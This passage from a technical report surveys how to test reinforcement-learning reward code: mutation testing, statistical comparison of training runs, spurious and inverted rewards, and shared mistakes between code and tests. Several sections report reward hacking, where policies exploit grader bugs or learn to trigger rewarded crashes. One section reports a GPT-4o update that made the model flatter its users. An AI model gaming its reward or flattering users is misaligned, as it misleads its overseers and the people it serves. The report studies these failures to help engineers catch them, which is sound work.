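Xin measured the opposite error, where a grader rejects a correct answer, by rewriting correct maths answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. The study used 4,990 answer keys and 43 kinds of change, including some that deliberately made the answer wrong, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. On the kinds of answer each grader is meant to handle, the best accepted 95.2% of the equivalent answers and the worst 53.8%.

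The two graders with the lowest scores both used the Math-Verify library, with different settings, and they disagreed on half the pairs. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. A model trained with such a grader could lose reward for a correct answer that ends in a full stop.

Another grader accepted 87.3% of the equivalent answers and failed to return a verdict on the other 12.7%. If its programmer had counted exceptions as passes, it would have scored 100% on this test, so a test set of only right answers can make a dangerous fault look like an improvement.

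### What remains unknown about outright inversion

None of these studies deliberately swapped a grader's pass and fail verdicts. Ray's work comes closest to mutating graders, but none of the 11 kinds of fault on Ray's list makes that swap. The studies by Xin, Abrich, and Du and colleagues examined graders that already had pass and fail the right way round, so they don't show how often a team's own tests would catch a reversed exit code.

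Their methods should easily catch a complete inversion, because each includes answers known to be right. Abrich, for example, first confirmed that the graders passed the unedited runs, all of which an inverted grader would have failed.

A partial inversion could go unnoticed for longer. Every Harbor task has its own script, so one script out of 1,000 could read the exit code backwards with almost no effect on the average reward. The engineer therefore has to run at least two submissions on every task: the reference solution, which should score 1, and an empty submission, which should normally score 0. If each run takes ten seconds, checking 1,000 tasks takes less than six hours on one processor.

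### How much wrongly accepted answers changed training

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. The reward came from the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, in one set of runs and from about 105 extra tests per exercise in the other. Everything else was the same, and each set had five runs of 400 steps.

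The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang graded both groups of models on new exercises with extra tests, and the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points for that gap. The weak tests inflated the training score but did little measurable harm to the model.

Some of the extra tests were faulty. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Even so, the weak original tests sometimes determined the whole update. In 12% of the groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the extra ones.

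The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training. This may explain why the result is much milder than in the "python" experiment, where one word earned a reward on any question. Here, each wrong program passed only the tests for its own exercise. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and also found little effect on average, but makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

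Zhang could predict before training which exercises would give wrong rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang took the ones that passed the original tests and calculated the share that failed the extra tests. Exercises with a higher share tended to give more wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

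## Short training runs as a further test

Some faults produce correct scores in every test and do damage only after the policy has learned something. One example is a KL estimate that turns negative during training. Similarly, a grader that rewards crashes does more harm as the model learns to cause them. To catch such faults, an engineer can train a small model, or train the real one briefly, and examine what it has learned.

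An engineer can also use short training runs to evaluate a mutant, training some policies with the original code and some with the mutant, then comparing them. This takes far more computation than an ordinary test. The results are also harder to interpret, because training is random and the reward itself may be faulty.

### Scoring a run without its own reward

In CartPole, a standard exercise, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 point per step, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. An untrained agent lasts about 20 steps. If a programmer negates the reward, the agent loses a point per step, so it scores highest by dropping the pole as fast as possible, which takes about ten steps. During training, the logged reward then rises from about −20 to about −10 while the agent gets worse at balancing the pole.

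The final value in the log can be misleading too. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) replaced every reward with zero in Pendulum, a task where all rewards are negative or zero. The log showed a return of 0, the best possible, but the trained policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on a correct copy of the task. A check that the reward had risen during training caught this fault because the log stayed flat. The same check would not reliably catch a negated reward, which can rise like a normal one.

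The engineer therefore has to score the policy with a measure that does not depend on the reward code. In CartPole, counting the steps before the pole falls is enough. For a language model, a team can grade answers with a program that shares no code with the training grader, or have people read a sample. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposes a strict version of this check for simulated tasks, using a separate copy of the environment that nobody working on the faulty agent can change.

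A reward with several terms needs several measures. For example, the question-answering reward from earlier penalizes broken formatting and length. If the format term has the wrong sign, the share of correct answers may rise as usual while format errors also rise. Measuring correctness, format errors and length separately would reveal this.

### When a difference between runs counts as a kill

Two training runs of the same correct code can reach very different scores because the network's starting weights and the agent's exploration are random. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents per setting on CartPole and on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. On LunarLander, agents trained with the PPO algorithm averaged 262 points with a standard deviation of 16, while those trained with DQN, another common algorithm, averaged 155 with a standard deviation of 84.

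Researchers therefore train one group of agents on the original code (healthy agents) and another on the mutant, and count the mutant as killed only if the groups differ by more than chance would explain. This is called statistical killing, and the table gives four rules for deciding when a mutant is killed. Tambon and colleagues compared the first three, and Thomas and colleagues used the last in their tool μPRL.

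| Rule | Comparison | The mutant dies if |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average rewards | One mutant agent with one healthy agent, for 20 pairs | The mutant agent earns less than 90% as much in at least 80% of pairs |
| Reward distributions | All mutant agents with all healthy agents | p is below 0.05 and the averages differ by at least half a standard deviation |
| Distance to healthy runs | Mutant-to-healthy distances with healthy-to-healthy distances | The distances pass the same test |
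| Fisher's test on paired agents | Successes and failures of two agents trained with the same random seed | p is below 0.05 in at least half of the pairs |

Lu, Sun and Sun proposed the ratio in 2022 for a single pair of agents, with a threshold of 80%. A single pair is unreliable. If the DQN scores on LunarLander follow a normal distribution, one healthy agent will earn less than 90% as much as another about 45% of the time. For PPO, whose scores vary less, this happens about 11% of the time. Requiring 80% of the pairs to agree prevents most of these false kills, but it also misses weaker faults.

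Comparing whole distributions uses the data better, but 20 agents per group is still a small sample. With groups of that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.9 standard deviations. On LunarLander, that is a loss of about 15 points out of 262 for PPO and about 76 out of 155 for DQN, so a mutant could cut DQN's score almost in half and still have a fair chance of surviving. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability takes about 64 agents per group.

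The distance rule looks at the shape of the distributions as well as their averages. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

H = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of agents in score range i. Tambon and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 20 agents from each group and calculated two sets of distances, one between samples of healthy agents and one between healthy and mutant samples. The rule can detect a fault that ruins only a few agents. But repeated draws from the same 20 agents add no new evidence and can make a chance difference look significant. A team that uses this rule should first apply it to two separate groups of healthy agents and confirm that it finds no difference.

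Fisher's test compares counts of successes and failures. If a healthy agent succeeds in 45 of 50 test episodes and its mutant partner succeeds in 35, p is about 0.02 and the pair counts as a kill. If the partner succeeds in 40, p is about 0.26 and the pair does not count as a kill. Thomas and colleagues trained ten pairs for each mutant configuration. They also repeated their analysis with bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, and reached the same verdict 88% of the time.

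One part of their rule is dangerous for reward code because it discards any pair in which the original agent does worse than the mutant, on the assumption that the original code is right. If the original reward is inverted and a mutant corrects it, the original agent will do worse in all ten pairs, and the rule will discard them all. An engineer testing a reward should treat a mutant that clearly beats the original as a warning about the original.

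### Which planted faults survived training

RLMutation, the tool built by Tambon and colleagues, has 11 mutation operators. The one closest to a reward bug adds random noise to every reward. The table shows the results for that operator under three of the rules. A2C is another training algorithm. "Survives" includes cases where the test had too little statistical power to decide.

| Task and algorithm | Pairs in which the mutant earned less than 90% | Reward distributions | Distance to healthy runs |
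|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 0% | Survives | Survives |
| CartPole, A2C | 25% | Killed | Killed |
| CartPole, DQN | 30% | Survives | Survives |
| LunarLander, PPO | 5% | Survives | Survives |
| LunarLander, A2C | 45% | Survives | Killed |
| LunarLander, DQN | 60% | Survives | Survives |

The noise survived the ratio rule in all six settings, the distribution test in five and the distance rule in four. The rules may not be at fault, because if the noise averages to zero, the best policy stays the same and the agent only learns more slowly. The 60% in the bottom row is also less striking than it looks, because two healthy DQN agents would differ by that much about 45% of the time.

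The distribution test easily caught cruder faults. It detected a wrong loss function in all six settings, and rewards in the wrong order in all four settings where that operator applies. A complete sign flip would probably be as easy to catch, but neither RLMutation nor μPRL has an operator for one.

Both tools also grade test environments, meaning the starting positions and physical settings in which engineers try out a trained agent, rather than tests of the reward code. Their results still matter for anyone scoring a short run, because an easy test can hide the damage a mutation does. Thomas and colleagues compared 50 starting positions that the original agent handled comfortably with 100 that a neural network had picked as likely to cause failures. For PPO on LunarLander, the average mutation score was 8% with the easy positions and 73% with the hard ones. Tambon and colleagues changed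 the masses of the cart and pole, and the distribution test then killed the noisy-reward mutant of PPO in three of four CartPole environments.

In *DRLMutation*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with 107 operators and five environments, including the driving simulator CARLA. They found that most of the operators could impair an agent's decisions without disturbing normal training. In the abstract, they classify the operators by what they change and how, but don't mention one that negates the reward.

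### What short runs cost

Training time depends mostly on the task. On Gou and Lu's workstation, a Pendulum run of 102,400 steps took about 13 seconds, and a run of 409,600 steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, took a little over a minute. A team that trained 20 agents for each of 60 mutants, plus 20 healthy agents for comparison, would need 1,220 runs. One after another, these would take about 4 hours on Pendulum and 22 hours on HalfCheetah. At the 2.4 seconds per mutant mentioned earlier, ordinary tests would finish in less than three minutes, so it makes sense to run those first and train only on the surviving mutants that nobody can judge by algebra.

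Detecting a complete inversion takes far fewer runs than detecting a subtle fault. If a team trains four policies on the original and four on the mutant, the probability that all four mutant policies score below the other four by chance is 1 in 70.

For large language models, even a few runs take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B used about 134,000 GPU hours, so eight runs of 1% of that length would take nearly 11,000. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would need perhaps a twentieth as much. But a small model can miss a fault that a stronger one would exploit because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a policy too weak to produce the answer that triggers a grader's bug cannot learn to exploit it. Factors other than size also matter. In an experiment they cite, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while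 Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Automatic judges of training code

A person usually judges whether a trained agent behaves correctly by watching it. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*. Their program generates ten random target policies and rewards the agent for following each one. If the agent doesn't follow its target more closely as training proceeds, or suddenly stops following it, the program counts that target as failed. It reports a bug if fewer than 70% of the targets succeed.

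They compared the program with five people who watched animations of the agents and studied the reward and loss curves. The test set had 56 faulty versions of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library. On Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, the people found 23 of 36 bugs and the program found 9. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the people found 8 of 20 and the program found 10.

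A later method has a firmer mathematical basis. Zhang, Song and colleagues, in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (2025), generate 20 small control problems for which a good controller is already known. Each problem has an energy function

V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is the system's state and P is a matrix chosen so that V falls at every step under the known controller. The reward is higher when V is lower and when the state is closer to its target. After training, the method tries each learned controller from 800 random states and counts how often V falls. If too many of the 20 controllers fail this check, it reports a bug.

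The test set contained 56 faulty and 56 correct implementations. The method classified 80.4% of them correctly with the best thresholds, and 75.2% on average over all 15 combinations of thresholds. Three human judges got 50%, the same as chance. They marked 76 implementations as faulty, of which 38 were. The procedure made this result likely, because each implementation came with six recordings and was marked as faulty if even one was judged abnormal. If judges wrongly call 17% of normal recordings abnormal, and their errors are independent, they will mark about two thirds of the correct implementations as faulty. The judges spent about six hours in total, while the automatic method took up to 129 hours on a laptop.

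Both methods supply their own rewards, so they test the training library without calling the project's reward function. They could expose an optimiser that lowers the reward instead of raising it, but they would miss an inverted reward function in the project.

### Values that change on the way to the trainer

A correct reward can also be corrupted between the environment and the trainer, especially when the two run in separate programs. Gou and Lu planted up to 23 such faults in four simulated tasks. They delayed rewards by a step, swapped them between copies of the environment, rounded them or set them to zero, and altered observations and actions in similar ways. None of the faults reversed the sign of a reward.

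Checks on learning curves missed most of the faults. When a fault changed at most a tenth of the values, checking that reward rose by a required minimum caught no more than one faulty run in ten. Even when the fault changed every value, this check caught only 33% to 48% of runs, depending on the task. On Pendulum, neither this check nor a comparison with ten healthy runs detected a one-step delay in every reward.

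Most of the undetected faults did little harm to the policy. Of the 728 runs that passed both checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy runs on a correct copy of the task. But the tasks were simple and gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold where rewards are rare or episodes are long.

Their remedy is a step ledger. One program records what the environment sends and receives at each step, another does the same for the trainer, and a third compares the two records. In 585 runs with planted faults, the ledger caught every fault and identified the first wrong value. It added about 3% to the training time on Pendulum. It would also catch a minus sign applied between the environment and the trainer. But if the reward function inside the environment has the wrong sign, the ledger can't detect the error because both records contain the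 same wrong number.

### Better maths scores from random rewards

A rising score on an independent benchmark does not prove that the reward has the right sign. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. They trained the model with GRPO on several rewards, some of them meaningless, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table gives the reported gains in percentage points.

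| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answer is correct, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Answer matches a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer has the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced nearly three quarters as much gain as correct ones. The effect depended heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition.

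*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in an update. Suppose the limit is 20% and the rewards are random, so they push each token's probability up and down equally often. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never become 1.2 times as likely, so the upper limit never stops an upward push. The lower limit stops downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72, so on balance the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 can hit both limits and gets no such advantage. Training therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with maths.

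Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2% on a benchmark released after the model. In this view, random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the idea by tracing the retrieval to particular layers of the network.

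*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that clipping mainly makes its answers less varied. It also found gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family and linked them to the model's strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

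Some of the reported gain may not be real improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat format, so training may partly restore an ability that the format had hidden. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and argue that some of the papers reported starting scores that were too low.

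None of the rewards in the table is inverted, since even a wrong label rewards only one particular wrong answer and an inverted grader rewards them all. Wu and colleagues tested an inverted reward, giving 0 for correct answers and 1 for everything else, on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. A short run can therefore distinguish a reward from its opposite on problems the model has not memorised.

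### Flipping the sign on purpose

These results suggest comparing a short run with control runs as well as with the untrained model. The engineer trains three versions that differ only in the reward: the reward as coded, the same reward negated, and a random number. The KL penalty keeps its sign in all three, because flipping it too could produce gibberish. Each version needs several random seeds. The table lists the possible outcomes on an independent measure and the most likely explanation for each.

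| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The code as written does best and the negated version worst | The overall sign is right |
| The negated version does best | The code as written contains an inversion |
| All three improve by similar amounts | The benchmark rewards something other than learning from the reward, such as memory or format |
| None of them changes | The run is too short, or the problems are too easy or too hard |

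The choice of problems matters as much as the number of runs. If the untrained model gets almost everything wrong, the negated version has little room to get worse. GRPO also needs groups that mix right and wrong answers. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a mixed group more than 99% of the time. A problem that it solves one time in 20 gives one only about a third of the time, so a short run on such problems would waste most of its computation.

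## How far a high mutation score can be trusted

A mutation score is the share of planted faults that a team's tests catch, but the team wants to know whether those tests would catch its programmers' own mistakes. No published study compares planted faults with real mistakes in reward code. In ordinary software, researchers have compared mutants with bugs that developers later fixed. Their results give good reason to use surviving mutants to find missing tests, but much less reason to treat the score as a measure of safety.

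### Tests that exposed real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. Much of the earlier evidence came from a single C program with 38 real faults. Using that program, Andrews and two colleagues (2005) had concluded that mutants resemble real faults, but a later team found only a weak link between the two.

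For each bug, Just and colleagues had the faulty code, the fixed code and at least one test that exposes the bug. They ran two test suites that differed only in that test on mutants of the fixed code. If mutants behave like real bugs, the added test should also kill some mutants that the other tests miss.

Adding a test that exposes a bug raised the mutation score in 362 of 480 comparisons, or 75%. (Some bugs had several such tests.) The added test increased line coverage in only 222 comparisons. In 153 of the other 258, the mutation score rose even though line coverage did not.

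For 262 of the 357 bugs (73%), the added tests killed at least one extra mutant, but the gain was often tiny. When coverage stayed the same, the added test killed two extra mutants on average, which would raise the score by 0.2 percentage points in a program with 1,000 mutants. A team that watches only the score could easily miss a difference that small, but without the added test, the two mutants would still appear in its list of survivors.

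### More tests, or better tests?

Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests, and a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs even if killing mutants is unrelated to finding bugs. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of killing any given mutant and, independently, a 2% chance of exposing a certain bug. Ten tests would kill 40% of the mutants on average and expose the bug 18% of the time. Fifty tests would kill 92% and expose the bug 64% of the time. Suites with higher scores would expose the bug more often, but among suites of the same size, the score wouldn't help predict which ones expose it.

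In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues checked this with 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. They drew thousands of random test suites for each bug. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when all the suites had the same size.

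The suites with the highest mutation scores still did better than others of equal size. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% with randomly chosen suites. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. They were not significantly better for 93 of the Java bugs and 9 of the C bugs.

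These results are compatible because a correlation describes the whole range of scores, while much of the benefit comes near the top. Papadakis and colleagues also found that for half the bugs, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the bug did, but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar to a given bug. The rest make the score less informative, which is another reason to base a reward's score on a short list of sign, scale and data faults.

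The score also depends on which mutants the team counts. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports that one set of tests scored 26% when the total included mutants in code that no test runs, and 41% when it excluded them. A target such as "at least 90%" therefore means little unless the team fixes the list of mutants and the rule for counting them.

A test that kills the mutant that turns `- penalty` into `+ penalty` would also catch a programmer making the same mistake. A team can therefore rely on the test for that bug without knowing how well mutation scores correlate with the detection of real bugs. That correlation matters for mistakes that none of the mutants reproduce.

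### Mutants in code review at Google

Google has used mutation testing since 2014. When a developer submits a code change for review, the system shows some of the mutants that survive the existing tests, at most one per line and seven per file. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* analyses almost 15 million of these mutants and compares the files containing them with files for which developers saw only line coverage.

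The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed when they worked on it again (a rank correlation of 0.9). With coverage reports alone, the correlation was −0.24. Existing tests also killed a growing share of the new mutants in these files, so the developers' earlier tests were catching faults beyond the ones that had prompted them. Projects chose whether to use the system, so the comparison was not randomised, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as larger code changes.

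They then examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of these, or 70%, the tests that came with the fix killed at least one mutant of the faulty code that had survived the earlier tests. If Google's system had shown the developer that mutant when the bug first appeared, the developer might have written a test that exposed the bug. This is the nearest real evidence for the earlier example, in which an engineer investigates a surviving mutant and finds that the reward function already has the wrong sign. But Google's developers might not have seen such a mutant, or might have killed it with a test that missed the bug.

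To learn why some bugs had no matching mutant, Just et al. inspected all 95 such bugs in their study, and the Google researchers inspected a random 50 of the 459 in theirs.

| Reason that no mutant matched | Java programs | Google sample |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator was too limited | 25 | 14 |
| Nobody had included a suitable operator | 7 | 13 |
| No obvious operator could imitate the bug | 63 | 23 |

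The top row includes six Java bugs in which a programmer had swapped two arguments of the same type. Writing `loss(rejected, chosen)` instead of `loss(chosen, rejected)` is the same mistake. Many of the Google bugs in the middle row involved a wrong variable or function name. Mutation operators that swap names can quadruple the number of mutants, which adds a lot of work across Google's code but little in a 20-line reward function.

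Adding more mutation operators wouldn't cover the bugs in the bottom row. Most of the 63 Java bugs there came from using the wrong algorithm, and the Google examples include faulty configurations and mistakes in a specification. These bugs made up about one in six of all the Java bugs and, if the sample is typical, one in seven of Google's. The equivalent bug in a reward is a formula that measures the wrong thing.

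Many mutants are also not worth writing a test for. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google's developers at first considered only 15% of mutants worth a test. Google raised this to 89% over six years by filtering out mutants, including those in code such as logging statements. The paper warns that tests for unproductive mutants make a suite harder to maintain without making it more effective. A team that insists on a score of 100% may therefore end up with worse tests.

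### Tests written by language models

These studies mostly used tests from people or older test generators. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the comparison with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. This time, the number of tests was almost unrelated to the mutation score. When the models worked from the corrected code, the score was a useful guide to which models wrote tests that caught real bugs, even when the suites were the same size.

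Zhao and colleagues did not calculate a mutation score when the models worked from the faulty code. Mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program, so it excludes any test that exposes a bug already in the code. An engineer preparing to test a reward can discard such a test without realizing that it has found a bug. Suppose five tests pass and a sixth, which requires short answers to beat long ones, fails because the length penalty has the wrong sign. Deleting the sixth test to get a clean start removes the only test that caught the error. The engineer should explain every failure before making any mutants.

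More test code doesn't guarantee a better score either. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), longer test suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.39 between lines of test code and mutation score. Line coverage was close to 100% and correlated only weakly with mutation score (0.11). A model asked for "more tests" may produce long files that run every line but check little.

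### Can training data have mutants?

Panichella and Liem accept that changing a finished model's weights or layers fits the usual idea of mutation testing, but they question whether changing its training data does. They compare training with test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained model to the program, and the labelled examples to the tests. Changing a label therefore changes the tests rather than the program, which is the reverse of mutation testing. Choices such as the number of layers are harder to classify, because they could be part of the program or part of a specification from which training produces the real program.

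Their other objection is that nobody can say when a trained model is nearly correct. An ordinary program should pass all its tests, but developers don't want a model to fit every training example, because it has then probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of those examples that won't hold elsewhere. Even a perfect result on held-out examples wouldn't prove that the model behaves as people intend. The size of a mutation is just as unclear, because one training step can change many weights, and repeating the same training can produce a quite different model even without a mutation.

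Panichella and Liem don't discuss reward functions. Their objections mostly don't apply there, because people write reward functions by hand. Designers can also say before training which way a reward should point, so a reward with one flipped sign is one edit away from a correct program. The objections apply more to the size of a reward term, which may have no single right value.

The reward also serves both as a test of the policy, which training revises until it scores well, and as the program that the engineers' own tests check. Flipping a sign in the reward and running those tests is traditional mutation testing. If the engineer instead trains new policies on the changed reward to see whether they get worse, Panichella and Liem's objection applies again, because the flip has changed what the policy is tested against.

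For preference data, the reply covers the order of known-answer pairs and the code that turns a person's click into a chosen and a rejected response. The click determines the right result, so a program that reverses it is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of the two responses. The reply doesn't cover the other labels, because people often disagree about which response is better and there may be no correct version to compare with. It also doesn't cover the trained reward model, whose scores have no exact right values. Changing 1,000 labels and retraining is a useful experiment on noise, but it doesn't produce a mutation score for the pipeline's tests.

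### What existing checks noticed in research code

Machine learning projects often have few tests. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) used a tool called MLReproMutate to plant changes in real research projects, and relied on whatever check each project already had, such as a test suite or a documented example. Shulepov chose the code version, the mutant and the check for all 39 cases before running any of them.

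Only 13 of the 39 cases ran at first, mostly because the software they depended on had changed. Repairing the set-up brought the number to 24. One mutant was equivalent, which left 23. The existing checks detected two of them, or 8.7%.

| Planted change | Mutants that made a real difference | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the random seed | 8 | 0 |
| Allow newer versions of a software package | 4 | 2 |
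| Stop balancing the classes when splitting the data | 6 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the number of cross-validation folds | 5 | 0 |

In both detected cases, the project checked only whether the program finished without an error, so the newer package must have made it crash. Checks of this kind would miss a flipped reward sign, because it doesn't make a program crash.

The 8.7% does not estimate how often the checks catch reward bugs, because none of the four operators changes a reward. It is also imprecise for the changes they do make. Even if the 23 cases were a random sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Some of the surviving mutants may also be harmless. A good test of a training method should arguably pass with any random seed, so the eight seed mutants are weak evidence of a gap in the checks. Without them, the checks detected two of 15 mutants.

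### Whether planted machine learning bugs look real

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant bugs in 222 working machine learning projects, producing more than 6,600 faulty versions. The model could change any part of the code, from data loading to evaluation. The researchers kept a faulty version only if it crashed or if its performance fell clearly below the normal variation between runs.

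A machine learning expert judged 30 randomly chosen bugs and found 27 of them plausible in real projects. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, and another expert might disagree. Ratings from a language model judge were lower, with nearly half the bugs scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. Many of the bugs also came with a code comment justifying the change, which may have made them look more natural.

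The expert judged that a programmer could have made most of these mistakes, but programmers may not make them in the same proportions. The projects also came mainly from prediction contests, so the results are weak evidence about reward code.

Two other results are a better guide to what a reward team might face. The AI models that tried to repair the projects did worst on the most realistic bugs, which often looked like reasonable design choices. They also struggled with bugs that left the validation score intact. In one case, an off-by-one error in the labels left the validation score at 0.953 while the final test score fell to 0.017. The validation code presumably used the same shifted labels, much as held-out preference pairs share a swap with the training pairs.

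Second, a good final score did not mean the bugs were gone. On 22 projects with ten bugs each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 restored performance to an average of 92% of the original level but fully repaired only three projects, often leaving individual bugs in place. Likewise, a reward with the wrong sign on one of its smaller terms can still train a policy that does well overall.

### When the code and its test share a mistake

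All of this assumes that the tests are right. A typo in the code is unlikely to appear in the test as well, but a programmer who has the sign convention backwards will write the same mistake into both.

Suppose a programmer wants to penalise harmful answers and uses a classifier that returns a number s between 0 and 1. The programmer thinks that s is the probability that the text is harmful, but it is really the probability that the text is harmless:

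```
def reward(quality, s):
    return quality - 2 * s
```

The programmer writes two tests. The first requires `reward(1, 0.1)` to be 0.8. The second is meant to check that a harmless answer beats a harmful one, so it requires `reward(1, 0.1)` to exceed `reward(1, 0.9)`. The last column of the table shows whether the harmless or the harmful answer actually scores higher when the two are equally good.

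| Change to the function | Exact value, should be 0.8 | "Harmless" beats "harmful" | What the reward really favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.8, passes | 0.8 and −0.8, passes | Harmful text |
| `- 2 * s` to `+ 2 * s` | 1.2, fails | 1.2 and 2.8, fails | Harmless text |
| Whole reward negated | −0.8, fails | −0.8 and 0.8, fails | Harmless text of low quality |
| `2` to `20` | −1, fails | −1 and −17, passes | Harmful text |
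| `2` to `0.2` | 0.98, fails | 0.98 and 0.82, passes | Harmful text |

The tests kill all four mutants, so the mutation score is 100%, yet training would favour harmful text. The tests would even reject a correct fix, because the killed mutant with `+ 2 * s` differs from the intended reward, `quality - 2 * (1 - s)`, only by a constant.

Mutation testing does expose a related mistake, in which the test takes its expected value from the code. Suppose the reward multiplies the number of words by `LENGTH_WEIGHT`, and the test imports the same constant to calculate the expected value. If a mutant changes the constant from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected value changes with it and the test still passes. The surviving mutant alerts the engineer to a problem with the test. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* is about expected values that change with the fault in this way. When the code and the test share a misunderstanding,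 the wrong number in the test stays fixed, so the test fails on the mutant and no survivor reveals the mistake.

The test should use the real classifier, just as tests of preference records should start at the real labelling screen. In the example, the engineer should replace the invented values of s with two real sentences, one friendly and one threatening, and run them through the classifier. The friendly one would get an s of perhaps 0.9 and a reward of −0.8, and the test would fail on the original code. To write this test, the engineer needs to know only which sentence is better, not the classifier's convention.

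A second person can help by writing down the expected order before reading the code, but two people who rely on the same misleading documentation may make the same mistake. A language model that sees the code is a poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that models given buggy code can write tests that expose the bug, but do so less often than models given a correct version. They also cite evidence that documentation helps models work out what faulty code was meant to do.

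## Replaying the recorded bugs, and what to watch once training starts

Nobody ran mutation tests on the projects in this record before their bugs appeared, so the verdicts below are counterfactual judgements. Each depends on whether a standard mutation operator could have produced the fault, whether the surviving mutant would have pointed to a missing test, and whether that test would have failed on the faulty code. The verdicts assume an engineer who also plants the custom faults described earlier and works out expected results from the purpose of the reward.

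The replay should also include two OpenAI cases that were not simple sign errors. In one, a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest. A reward meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers with creatures in them. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy style.

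| Case | Could a standard operator plant it? | Verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's flipped reward | Probably not, as the Python tools don't add a minus sign | Caught only by an end-to-end test | A negated-reward mutant would have led to a direction test, which fails on the flipped objective. |
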